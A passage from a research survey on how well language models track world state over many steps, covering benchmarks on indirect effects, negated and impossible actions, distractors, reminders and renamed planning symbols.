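In some systems, though, removing old reasoning badly hurts performance. Pai and Xian (2026, *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*) had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, use 196 calls to simple tools to compute the MD5 hash of a text, a standard 128-bit code. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. With its earlier reasoning in the context, the model produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs that gave a result. Its success rate collapsed when the researchers removed that reasoning. Putting the same text in the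 model's visible messages did not help, so the problem may be partly specific to the format that gpt-oss learned in training.

At 99% accuracy per call, 14% of runs would succeed. The 62% success rate that Pai and Xian report corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. But another 71 sessions with the same provider ended without a result, nearly half of them within the first 24 calls. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but this is too harsh because some were development runs that the researchers had aborted.

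### How many steps fit into one answer

Sinha and colleagues also gave models the whole list of words at once and asked for the sum. They measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out their working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get beyond six words. Thinking models did far better. The results below are from 2025, and the last column shows the accuracy per step that each result implies under the horizon formula.

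| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied accuracy per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did, yet their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The step counts are rough because the researchers could afford only 20 to 50 runs for each of these models.

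A sum is also an unusually easy test of long sequences. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so in theory a transformer could add them in parallel instead of one by one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that it doesn't affect the multi-turn version, where the words arrive one at a time. As a check, they had models multiply 2×2 matrices instead of adding numbers, a task that computer scientists generally believe doesn't allow the same shortcut. The pattern was similar. No model could multiply even two matrices without written working, but with it they could multiply much longer chains.

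### Measurements on models from 2026

Newer models can still lose track over a couple of thousand changes when each change depends on the ones before. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of 2,048 operations for a warehouse or a software release. Each of sixteen slots holds one item, and each operation rotates the items among two, three or four slots. Operations that the log marks as aborted or as part of a trial environment have no effect. The model reads the complete log and must say which item is in a given slot at the end.

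GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. On nine others, Opus reached the 128,000-token limit before answering. Both models reasoned before answering but could not run code. Both answered all 40 questions correctly when given the final contents of the slots. By the horizon formula, even Sol's low score corresponds to about 99.93% accuracy per line of the log.

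A few smaller trials suggest that the number of changes did more harm than the amount of text. In a pilot test, Sol failed on all four logs. It got all four right when the researchers marked every operation as cancelled, which kept the text the same length. It also got them right when the researchers inserted a correct list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. Four logs are very few, but the results agree with a simpler test of older models. GPT-4o and several models with about 70 billion parameters answered every question about a 320-line text correctly when no value in it changed, but made mistakes when the text contained 64 outdated values of the same item.

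Opus's method also affected whether it finished. In all 31 completed answers, it worked backward through the log from the slot in question, so it followed only one item. In six of the nine unfinished attempts, it started from the beginning and tried to track all sixteen slots.

Still newer models also score lower on longer sequences in at least one harder task. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. In one part of the test, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code tool fell to about a fifth of their short-sequence level at 13 stages. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Because the task also requires programming and a grasp of physical motion, these scores do not show how much of the decline comes from state tracking.

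## Indirect, negated and impossible effects

A question can be as hard for a language model after one action as after a long sequence. In *ACTIONREASONINGBENCH* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o listed an object's properties correctly 88% of the time after one action and 67% of the time after 19. When asked which actions were possible, it was right only 27% of the time after one action and 42% after 19.

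Sentences about actions can bear on the world state in four ways. In the world of boxes and keys:

| Kind | Example | Correct update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect | Someone takes the brass key from Box 1. | The key is in the person's hand and no longer in the box. |
| Indirect effect | Someone carries Box 2 into the hall. | The silver key inside is now in the hall too. |
| Negated action | Someone does not open Box 2. | Nothing changes. |
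| Impossible action | Someone takes the brass key from Box 1, but it is already gone. | The precondition fails, and the rules of the world decide what follows. |

Whether an effect is direct depends on how the designer writes the rules. In PlanBench's Blocksworld, "Y is clear" is a listed effect of unstacking X from Y. Handa and colleagues removed it from the action and defined "clear" in a general rule instead. The blocks behave as before, but the model now has to derive that Y is clear.

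Their benchmark covers eight domains from planning competitions, described in English, and has six types of question. Four are basic and cover the properties of one object, the whole state, which actions are possible, and what an action changes. The models' average accuracy on these ranged from 59% to 74%. It was 33% on questions that ask for a number and 51% on questions that combine several basic ones. Handa and colleagues report a drop of 17.9 percentage points on these two harder types, but that figure gives more weight to the combined questions because there are more of them. With equal weights, the drop would be about 23 points. Some of the drop has little to do with state tracking, since a model can know which actions are possible and still miscount them.

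### Indirect effects

To test indirect effects, Handa and colleagues added rules that build on one another. In Blocksworld, a block is stable if it is clear and on the table. It can be painted if it is stable and the robot's hand is empty, and it is on display if it can be painted and has nothing on top.

Suppose block A is on block B, which stands on the table. When the robot unstacks A, B becomes clear and therefore stable, but nobody can paint it yet because the robot's hand is full. When the robot puts A down on the table, its hand becomes empty, so B can be painted and is on display, even though the robot hasn't touched B.

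GPT-4o answered none of the open questions about such worlds correctly, and o1-preview, an early thinking model, answered 18.4%. The published standard errors imply that there were only 38 questions and that o1-preview got seven right. With so few questions, GPT-4o's true rate could be as high as about 8%, and o1-preview's could be from 9% to 33%. The scoring was also strict, because an answer had to list every relevant property, including the false ones.

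The results were less bad on true-or-false questions. GPT-4o got 81% right after one action but 57% after 10 and after 19, which is close to guessing. o1-preview scored 86%, 79% and 71% respectively, though the last two scores exclude a group of questions it did not answer. Thinking probably helped, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Handa and colleagues read the open answers and found that GPT-4o often left out the indirect facts altogether, even though the rules were in the prompt. They suspect that it had memorized the original competition domains, which lack the added rules, but they did not test this. The thinking model found most of the indirect facts but had more trouble with the false ones.

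Long sequences also reduce accuracy more for indirect effects than for direct ones. On the questions without the added rules, accuracy on directly changed facts stayed about the same as sequences grew from one action to 19, while accuracy on derived facts fell. Accuracy also fell on facts that no action can change, such as which places are connected, perhaps because a long list of actions never mentions them.

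### Actions that did not happen

A negated action should be easy to track, because it leaves the world unchanged. *Multi-Constraint State Tracking with Negation* (Sar, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with MCST, a set of 100,847 questions about short stories in 12 everyday settings, such as offices, hospitals and restaurants. The people in the stories pick up objects, put them down and move around. Some sentences are negated, such as "Emma does not place the book on the shelf".

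GPT-4o scored highest of the 14 models, at 59% overall. It scored 78% at the easiest level, which has no negated actions, and 35% at the hardest, where about 40% of the actions are negated. The harder levels also have more people, more objects, longer stories and a grid to move on. To isolate the effect of negation, Sar and colleagues compared matched stories that differed in the share of negated actions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

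| Model | No negated actions | 20% negated | 40% negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 72.4 | 61.2 | 49.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.8 | 60.4 | 48.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.1 | 57.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 65.4 | 53.8 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.2 | 51.7 | 39.8 |

All five models lost 23 or 24 points. The number of sentences apparently stayed the same, so stories with more negation had fewer real changes to track, yet the models did worse on them. The loss is oddly uniform for models that started up to nine points apart. The models may share a weakness, or something in the questions may be responsible.

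In 47% of the 500 negation errors that Sar and colleagues read, the model treated the negated action as if it had happened. In another 12%, it handled the negation correctly at first but included the action's effect a few steps later.

These results cannot show whether thinking helps, because all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a thinking model. Asking for chain of thought raised average accuracy on negation from 42% to 46%, but the models could write at most 512 tokens, which is little room to work through a story with up to 25 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, made no mistakes on Guo, Fang and colleagues' four fully cancelled warehouse logs. This is a small sign that newer models handle negation better, but ignoring a whole log is easier than picking out a few cancelled operations among many real ones.

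### Impossible steps and hidden changes in a plan

When a model writes its own plan, it has to avoid impossible actions and foresee indirect effects. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models plan 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. A program then carried out each plan and recorded two kinds of failure.

An impossible step violates a precondition, as when the cook picks up an egg while already holding a bowl. In a hidden failure, every step meets its preconditions but the result is still bad. For example, if the cook slices raw chicken on a cutting board and then chops salad vegetables on it without washing it, bacteria spread from the chicken to the board and then to the salad, and no later step can undo this. The program also classifies simpler oversights, such as leaving the stove on, as hidden failures.

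The table shows the percentage of plans with each kind of failure. For the last two columns, Lu and colleagues told the models to check the state, the preconditions and possible hazards before every action.

| Model | Impossible step | Hidden failure | Impossible step, with checks | Hidden failure, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 74 | 56 | 38 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 32 | 75 | 24 |
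| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85 | 29 | 35 | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 52 | 99 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96 | 48 | 62 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 46 | 99 | 37 |

Without the checks, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced only 17 flawless plans out of 100. The models' accuracy on single steps is higher than these scores. The tasks take about 25 steps, so GPT-5.4's 26 plans without an impossible step correspond to roughly 95% accuracy per step. GPT-5.4 was also running at low thinking effort.

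The models' hidden failures differed in seriousness. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 29 plans with a hidden failure, 28 had at least one that the cook could not undo. For GPT-5.4 it was 24 of 56, and the other 32 had only hidden failures that the cook could still correct.

The last two columns do not isolate the effect of thinking, because Lu and colleagues introduced the new instructions at the same time as they raised GPT-5.4's thinking effort from low to high and turned on thinking for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models then wrote far fewer plans with impossible steps. Of the four models that got only the new instructions, only DeepSeek V3.2 wrote fewer such plans. This suggests that thinking helps a model avoid impossible actions. Hidden failures became less common in all six models, with or without extra thinking.

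When GPT-5.4 acted one step at a time and saw the result of each action in the kitchen, impossible steps fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but hidden failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. This feedback did not reveal the hidden failures, and Lu and colleagues point out that the extra actions GPT-5.4 took to fix other mistakes created more chances for contamination.

### Misreading, losing track and mispredicting

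A model can give a wrong answer about a world because it misreads what is in plain view, loses track of the world's state over several steps, or mispredicts what an action will cause. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests each of these with separate questions. It follows *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), which distinguishes false beliefs about the world from poor plans based on correct beliefs.

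The questions cover three kinds of world. In grid puzzles, a model might have to report the color of a ball (reading), work out how far a river has carried an object (tracking), or say which tiles a rising flood will leave passable (prediction). In chess, it might have to say whether White can capture a certain pawn, count the captures in a long game without seeing the board, or judge the position after a hypothetical move. The third world is the recorded command history of a coding agent, for which GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and answers from the agent's logs and files.

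The table shows error rates in percent, first without thinking and then with a medium amount.

| Model | World | Misreading | Losing track | Mispredicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Grid | 0 → 0 | 5 → 6 | 25 → 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | Chess | 47 → 0 | 85 → 0 | 43 → 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Command history | 18 → 1 | 16 → 3 | 7 → 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Grid | 3 → 1 | 5 → 6 | 20 → 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Chess | 33 → 11 | 31 → 8 | 49 → 44 |
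| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Command history | 26 → 18 | 12 → 11 | 10 → 9 |

Thinking almost eliminated GPT-5.5's errors in chess, including those caused by losing track of the game over dozens of moves. Without thinking, it could write only 256 tokens, so much of the gain may come from having room to work out the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also tracked chess games much better with thinking, but its predictions hardly improved.

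Predictions in the grid puzzles did not improve for either model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states, but they did not test this. The averages also cover puzzles with very different results. In the flood puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 made no errors without thinking, while o3, a thinking model, was wrong 43% of the time. A general inability to predict effects does not easily explain these results.

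Some questions about the command histories tested whether a model recognized that the evidence was insufficient. GPT-5.5 got 19% of these wrong without thinking, 23% with medium thinking and 16% with high thinking. More thinking therefore does not guarantee that a model will notice when it cannot know the state.

### Rules that the prompt leaves out

A model can track a world correctly and still lose marks if the test relies on a convention it was never told. This objection is stronger against some of these benchmarks than others.

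Handa and colleagues put all the added rules in the prompt, so hidden rules do not explain GPT-4o's score of zero. However, their printed example does not list the properties a complete answer must cover. The model has to infer that "block 7 cannot be painted" belongs in the answer, which may explain some of GPT-4o's omissions. The true-or-false questions avoid this problem.

The ordinary prompt in MCST relies on the plain meaning of "does not". Sar and colleagues also tried telling models to leave the state unchanged after a negated action. Average accuracy on negation rose only from 46% with chain of thought to 50% with this instruction, so misunderstanding how negation affects the state explains little of the loss in accuracy.

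Another, more troublesome MCST rule limits each simulated person to holding two or three objects, but the printed prompts and text examples don't mention it. Sar and colleagues nevertheless attribute 24% of counting errors to ignoring this limit. One of their sample questions also has an answer that does not follow from the story: Emma starts at position (5,5), does not move east, and ends up at (5,7). Fifteen students averaged 94%, which suggests such faults are uncommon, but they had a 30-minute tutorial and 20 practice problems with feedback, and may have learned conventions that the models never saw.

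The objection is strongest for the hidden failures in the kitchen. Lu and colleagues gave the models the preconditions and effects of the actions, but neither the basic prompt nor the printed action definitions mention contamination. They also tested parts of the longer prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Instructions to track the state cut impossible steps from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left hidden failures at about 1.1. Instructions to check for hazards cut hidden failures to 0.55, and both together cut them to 0.34. GPT-5.4 apparently did not treat hygiene as part of the task until it was told to check for hazards, and tracking the state helped it avoid contamination only with that instruction. The test is fair for a robot cook, which should wash the cutting board without being told, but the hidden-failure score does not measure state tracking alone.

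Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a missing rule directly. In one grid puzzle, gates stay open once triggered, and the room either has a notice explaining this or has no notice. GPT-5.5 with thinking was wrong 38% of the time with the notice and 36% without it. Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking did worse with the notice (42% wrong) than without it (28%). Missing information therefore does not seem to be the main difficulty in this puzzle. However, a notice inside the world is weaker than an instruction in the prompt, and the notices in some of the other puzzles are false.

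## Distractors: irrelevant sentences, facts and steps

Distractors are material in a prompt that the model should ignore. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Freda Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual test, which adds irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems. Researchers have since tried many other kinds of distractor, and their results look contradictory. In one test, most of the small models ignored 32 useless rules, but in another, a block of irrelevant text made a small model lose count in every run.

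### Five kinds of distractor

Suppose a model reads about boxes and keys and has to say what Box 2 contains. The silver key starts in Box 2 and is still there at the end in every case below.

| Distractor | Example | What the model has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated sentence | "The ferry was late again on Tuesday." | That the sentence is about something else |
| Fact about another entity | "Box 5, in the cellar, holds a copper key." | Which box each fact belongs to |
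| Unused rule | "If a box is green, its key opens the shed." (No box is green.) | That the rule never applies |
| No-effect step | "Someone takes the silver key out of Box 2 and puts it straight back." | What the action does, and that the result is the same as before |
| Block of text between steps | Two paragraphs of fire regulations before every action | Where the story continues, and what state it had reached |

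A model can recognize the ferry sentence as irrelevant from its vocabulary alone. The fact about Box 5 uses the same words as the question, so the model has to distinguish the two boxes. The no-effect step is harder to dismiss, because the model must follow both halves of the action to tell that the key ends up where it started. Steps are easier to dismiss if they act on a different box, or if somebody planned them but never carried them out.

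A block of text between steps repeats before every action, separating each new action from the last state the model wrote down.

### Unused rules and unrelated facts

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a starting fact and four rules that led from it to the question (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), with random strings in place of the letters. The researchers mixed in 1 to 128 rules about other strings. The models had to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

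With 32 unused rules, 15 of the 16 models were right at least 95% of the time, and the other, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 90% of the time. With 128 unused rules, at least five models still had perfect scores, but three small models fell to 80%. DeepSeek-R1 14B had already fallen to 65% with 64 unused rules. Each score comes from only 20 prompts, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 84%.

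The correct answer in this part of the test was always "True", so a model that always said "True" would have scored perfectly. Some of the models may have had this bias. When the researchers added a statement that contradicted the chain and counted "Indeterminate" as correct, the non-thinking models usually still answered "True", though the prompt did not tell them what to answer if the rules conflicted. The task is also easier than state tracking in one respect, because no rule changes a fact and a model only has to follow matching names from one rule to the next.

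An average score can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described a line of people with facts such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of the two people at the ends. When they added facts about unrelated names, GPT-5-mini's total score hardly changed, but 14.8% of its answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because the model picked its words partly at random and was right only about 70% of the time on the plain version.

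### Distractors that resemble the question

*†DAGGER* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar, 2026) adds distractors to arithmetic word problems in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. The added sentences always involve people, objects or events from the original problem. Some give a quantity that belongs to somebody else, and some give another measurement of the same objects, such as their weight when the question is about their number. Others describe events with no net effect, such as a purchase that someone planned but did not make. GPT-4.1 and a native speaker checked that the answers stayed the same.

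The table shows results for the larger of the two problem sets. The last column gives the average answer length for problems with distractors.

| Model | Accuracy without distractors (%) | Accuracy with distractors (%) | Tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 54 | 13 | 710 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54 | 36 | 662 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55 | 27 | 399 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61 | 29 | 743 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 49 | 612 |
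| Qwen3 4B, thinking | 78 | 63 | 3,522 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 81 | 67 | 3,534 |

Models made the most errors when the distractor was a quantity that belonged to somebody else. Error rates on those problems ranged from 46% to 94%, compared with 24% to 81% for other measurements and 27% to 86% for events with no effect. The two thinking models lost less accuracy than the others, but they wrote about five times as much, and the distractors nearly doubled the length of their answers.

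Al Nazi and colleagues also trained models to write out a calculation as a graph and mark each number as relevant or not. A program then computed the result. With this method, distractors lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 12 to 14 points, and the model needed only about 360 tokens per problem. Marking the irrelevant numbers accounted for part of the benefit. In a comparison without the final training stage, this marking raised accuracy by five points on problems with distractors and by less than one point on the original problems.

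Distractors also lower the scores of larger thinking models. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven thinking models on 11 sets of questions in areas such as document search, mathematics and tool use. The researchers added a random document, a random chat or a text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9% with random documents, 20% with random chats and 38% with the question-like texts.

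These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply. The largest drop in the study was 80.6%, for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, mainly because its score on a set of customer-service tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, its drop would be about 45%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's would be 29% instead of 38%. Gemini's score on a test of social bias fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with the question-like texts, according to Lee and colleagues' table, although they attribute this drop to random text. Random chats lowered the score only to 84.0, and random documents only to 90.0.

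They sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity. As similarity increased, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so the amount of text doesn't explain the extra reasoning. The models apparently used it to check whether the similar distractors were relevant.

Models with tools such as search and a calculator did better than models without them on clean questions, but worse on questions with distractors. Prompts designed to help models find the relevant material made little difference. Training with rewards for correct answers raised Qwen3-4B's average score on questions with question-like texts from 24.6 to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4.

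### Steps that change nothing

Arithmetic problems and document searches mostly don't require a model to track a changing state. One test in *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The prompt gives twelve entities a starting number of points and lists gains and losses, and the model reports the final points of one, two or four entities. In the control version, all the updates apply to entities the question doesn't ask about, so the correct answers are the starting values.

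GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Command A answered all 60 control questions correctly without thinking. Llama 3.3 70B answered 53 of them correctly, but only 4 of the 60 questions in which the updates affected the answer. Small models did badly even on the control version. Nine of them gave a total of 95 usable answers to questions about one entity, and 86 of those were wrong, although no step had affected that entity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero because they reached the 48-token limit before giving a usable answer.

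Another 100 questions contain neighboring updates that cancel out, as when a player gains three points and then loses three. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini answered all of them correctly, GPT-5.2 answered 99, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 47. The first three models did worse on 60 questions in which three to seven updates changed the result. GPT-5.2 got 56 of these right, Haiku 39 and GPT-4.1 mini 36.

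A model that always copied the starting value would have scored perfectly on both the control questions and the cancelling updates. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 did not always use this shortcut, because they also answered all 60 of the matching questions with real updates correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 57 of these correctly. Llama 3.3 70B answered only 4 correctly, so its high control score is weak evidence that it understood what the steps did.

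Everyday tasks mix steps that have no effect with real changes. A good test would keep the real changes the same and vary only the number of no-effect steps between them. As Hou and colleagues describe it, the Latent List task from 2024 comes close, because it pads a long series of changes to a list with operations that leave the list unchanged, including some that cancel each other out.

The evidence for newer models is more indirect. The four fully cancelled warehouse logs that GPT-5.6 Sol got right contained no real changes. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model a grid of about 250 cells and a list of events that move, paint or merge its contents. With high thinking effort, Sol got the whole grid right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. The benchmark varied the number of events but kept the share that changed the grid within fixed limits, so its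 results do not show how much events that change nothing reduce accuracy.

### A block of text before every step

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Thomas Serval tested the effect of repeating irrelevant text before every step of a task. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, keeps a ledger for 400 steps. Each message contains a four-character code, two whole numbers and a random string. The model replies with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. The rules appear only once, at the start, and all of the model's answers stay in its context.

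Serval scored the parts of each answer separately. The counter tests whether the model can carry a value forward, since it goes up by one each time and nobody reminds the model of the count. The code and the sum depend only on the current message, so they measure local processing. The table gives results from one of the two computers he used, and results from the other were similar.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count | Wrong codes or sums |
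| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0.77% |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 of 20 | 63% | 0.58% |
| The codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 84% | 0.57% |
| The rules again | 6 of 8 | 33% | 0.69% |

Without added text, the counter made no error in 8,000 steps. With the irrelevant block, it failed in every run, while local processing changed little. The contrast is less extreme than it looks, because the chance of a first counter error was only about 0.7% per step, close to the error rate for codes and sums. At that rate, a run has about a 6% chance of reaching step 400 without a counter error. Counter errors also do more damage, since a wrong count usually spoils all the lines after it, while a wrong sum spoils only one.

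The list of codes already seen was relevant because it helped the model recognize duplicates, reducing those errors to about a quarter of their usual rate. Yet the list disrupted the counter more than the irrelevant block did, and sooner, with the first counter error at a median of step 18 rather than step 114. Irrelevance therefore can't fully explain the counter errors.

Serval expected the relevance of the codes to matter, so he replaced the real codes with invented ones in the same format. In runs of 200 steps, the counter failed in 19 of 20 cases with each list. This result did not support his prediction, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference. A list that looks like the ledger may interfere with the counter whatever it contains, but the experiment could not confirm that.

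Total prompt length is not a good explanation. The blocks did not stay in the history, and at step 100 they made the prompt only 7% to 14% longer. Without any block, the prompt later grew well beyond that length, and the counter still made no mistakes.

### A wrong count and a reminder

To find out where the model gets its count from, Serval added ten to the count in one of the model's own earlier answers, at about step 100, and let the run continue without any added text. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number and did not correct itself. This differs from self-conditioning, in which old errors lead to new ones, because the model still added exactly one at each step.

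He then repeated the experiment with a short reminder, such as "last valid counter = 104", before each later message. All 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. The model followed the reminder even though its own previous line contradicted it.

A wrong statement does not always have such a lasting effect. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports an experiment that inserted false facts into reasoning models' chains of thought. On logic problems, the models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the paper's robustness measure. A model can check a false fact against the logic problem in its prompt, but it can check the ledger count only by recounting a hundred or more messages.

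In his last experiment, Serval combined the irrelevant block with different kinds of reminder, in 20 runs of 200 steps each.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant block | 15 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and a neutral sentence | 19 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and an exact reminder every time | 0 | 0% |
| Irrelevant block and one reminder, after the first error | 15 | 21% |

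The neutral sentence was as long as the reminder, so the reminder did not work merely by adding text. It might have worked partly because it was worded like an instruction. There were no failures in 20 runs with constant reminders, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%.

A single reminder did not reliably correct the count. Of the 15 runs that received one, five never returned to the correct count. In eight, the count stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those runs later went wrong again. A program with access to the correct count supplied all the reminders, so a working system would need its own reliable record of the state to do the same.

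### Which explanations researchers have tested

These studies used different distractors, tasks and model sizes, and only some let the model reason before answering. Any of these differences could explain why some distractors did no harm and others did a great deal, but researchers have tested some of these explanations much better than others.

| Possible explanation | What researchers have varied |
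| --- | --- |
| Similarity to the question | Several kinds of distractor, with the same models and questions |
| A value that must be carried forward | Separate parts of the same answers, in one small model |
| Thinking | Only different models, with and without thinking |
| Model size | Sizes from 3 to 12 billion parameters within a model family, on arithmetic |

Similarity is the explanation with the broadest support. Lee and colleagues and Al Nazi and colleagues both found that the kind of distractor matters when the questions stay the same. Similarity would also explain why random sentences from the Brown Corpus did not measurably reduce ChatGPT's performance in 2023. Yang suggests that these sentences were even easier to ignore when the steps contained random strings, which look nothing like English prose. But question-like distractors can also suggest a wrong answer, so they differ from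 random text in more than similarity.

Serval's ledger is the best test of carrying a value forward, because the counter and the sum appeared in the same line and followed the same block of text. Needing earlier information doesn't seem to be enough to make a task vulnerable to irrelevant text. Recognizing duplicates also depends on earlier messages, and the irrelevant block had no clear effect on it, though the experiment can't rule out a doubling of errors. The counter is different because the model takes each new value from its own last answer, so a mistake carries over to the next line. The unused rules in the logic test could not cause such lasting errors, since the models answered only once.

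The evidence on whether thinking helps is mixed. Thinking models lost less accuracy than most others on the Bangla problems, but in *Lost in the Noise*, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. These results are compatible, because a confusing distractor may make a model think longer and also make it more likely to fail, even if it would have done worse without thinking. Neither study compared the same model with thinking on and off. In the logic test, thinking models did not consistently handle unused rules better than the others.

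In all three model families that Al Nazi and colleagues tested, the larger model lost fewer points. Among the thinking models in *Lost in the Noise*, the three smallest lost between 41% and 81% of their average score to question-like texts, while the four largest lost between 30% and 38%. Of those four, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on clean questions and lost the most.

Serval tested four sizes of Qwen3 on the ledger without any added text. The counter failed in 14 of 20 runs with 4 billion parameters, in none with 8 or 14 billion, and in two with 32 billion. He tested added blocks of text only on the 8-billion-parameter model with thinking turned off, so a larger model, or one with thinking turned on, might still count correctly when text is added.

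## Changed wording: paraphrases, renamed symbols and small edits

ChatGPT did worst in Yang and Ettinger's 2023 test when they reversed what "True" and "False" meant. Researchers have changed the wording of problems in several other ways, and the correct answer depends on the change. Suppose a key is in Box 2, someone takes it out, and a model has to say whether it is still there. The correct answer is "no".

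| Change | Example | Correct answer after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewording (paraphrase) | "takes the key out" becomes "removes the key" | Still "no" |
| Symbol obfuscation | "key" becomes "zolm" and "Box 2" becomes "vrk-2" everywhere | Still "no", now about the zolm |
| Small edit | "takes the key out" becomes "does not take the key out" | "Yes" |
| Rule reversal | "Yes" now means that the key is gone | "Yes", although the key is still gone |

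A small edit changes the answers to only some questions. For example, the edit in the table doesn't affect the answer to a question about Box 1.

Deciding whether a rewording keeps the meaning takes judgment. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reworded instructions for a robot arm, and checks rejected 2% to 9% of the rewrites, depending on the type. One rejected rewrite changed careful placing to dropping, although an automatic measure rated its similarity to the original at 0.93 out of 1. Without such checks, a test may count a model as fragile when it has correctly followed a different instruction.

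### Planning with random names

Corrêa and colleagues made a second version of each of their 360 planning tasks by replacing the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings. Conventional planning programs don't use the meaning of names, so the renaming doesn't change their results. The language models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common pitfalls, but no tools. A standard validation program checked every plan.

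The table shows how many tasks each model solved with ordinary names and with random ones. The last two columns split the eight domains into two groups of 180 tasks each.

| Model | All tasks | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
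| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

When random names replaced ordinary ones, GPT-4.1, an older model without thinking, fell from 20 solved tasks to none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer tasks, a 6% drop, and still nearly matched the best conventional planner, which solved 234. Part of this drop may be due to chance. The difference would have a standard error of about 13 tasks if the two sets of results were independent, but the true uncertainty is probably smaller because the underlying tasks are the same. On Transport tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more with random names than with ordinary ones. GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64 are too large to be due to chance.

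Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's thinking to check for memorized domains, and the table groups the domains by whether the model recognized them. It consistently recognized the four in the first group from their structure. For example, it might identify Sokoban from a task about pushing boxes around a grid. It never recognized the other four. The model lost seven tasks in each group, whereas it should have lost more in the unrecognized domains if it had relied mainly on remembered solutions.

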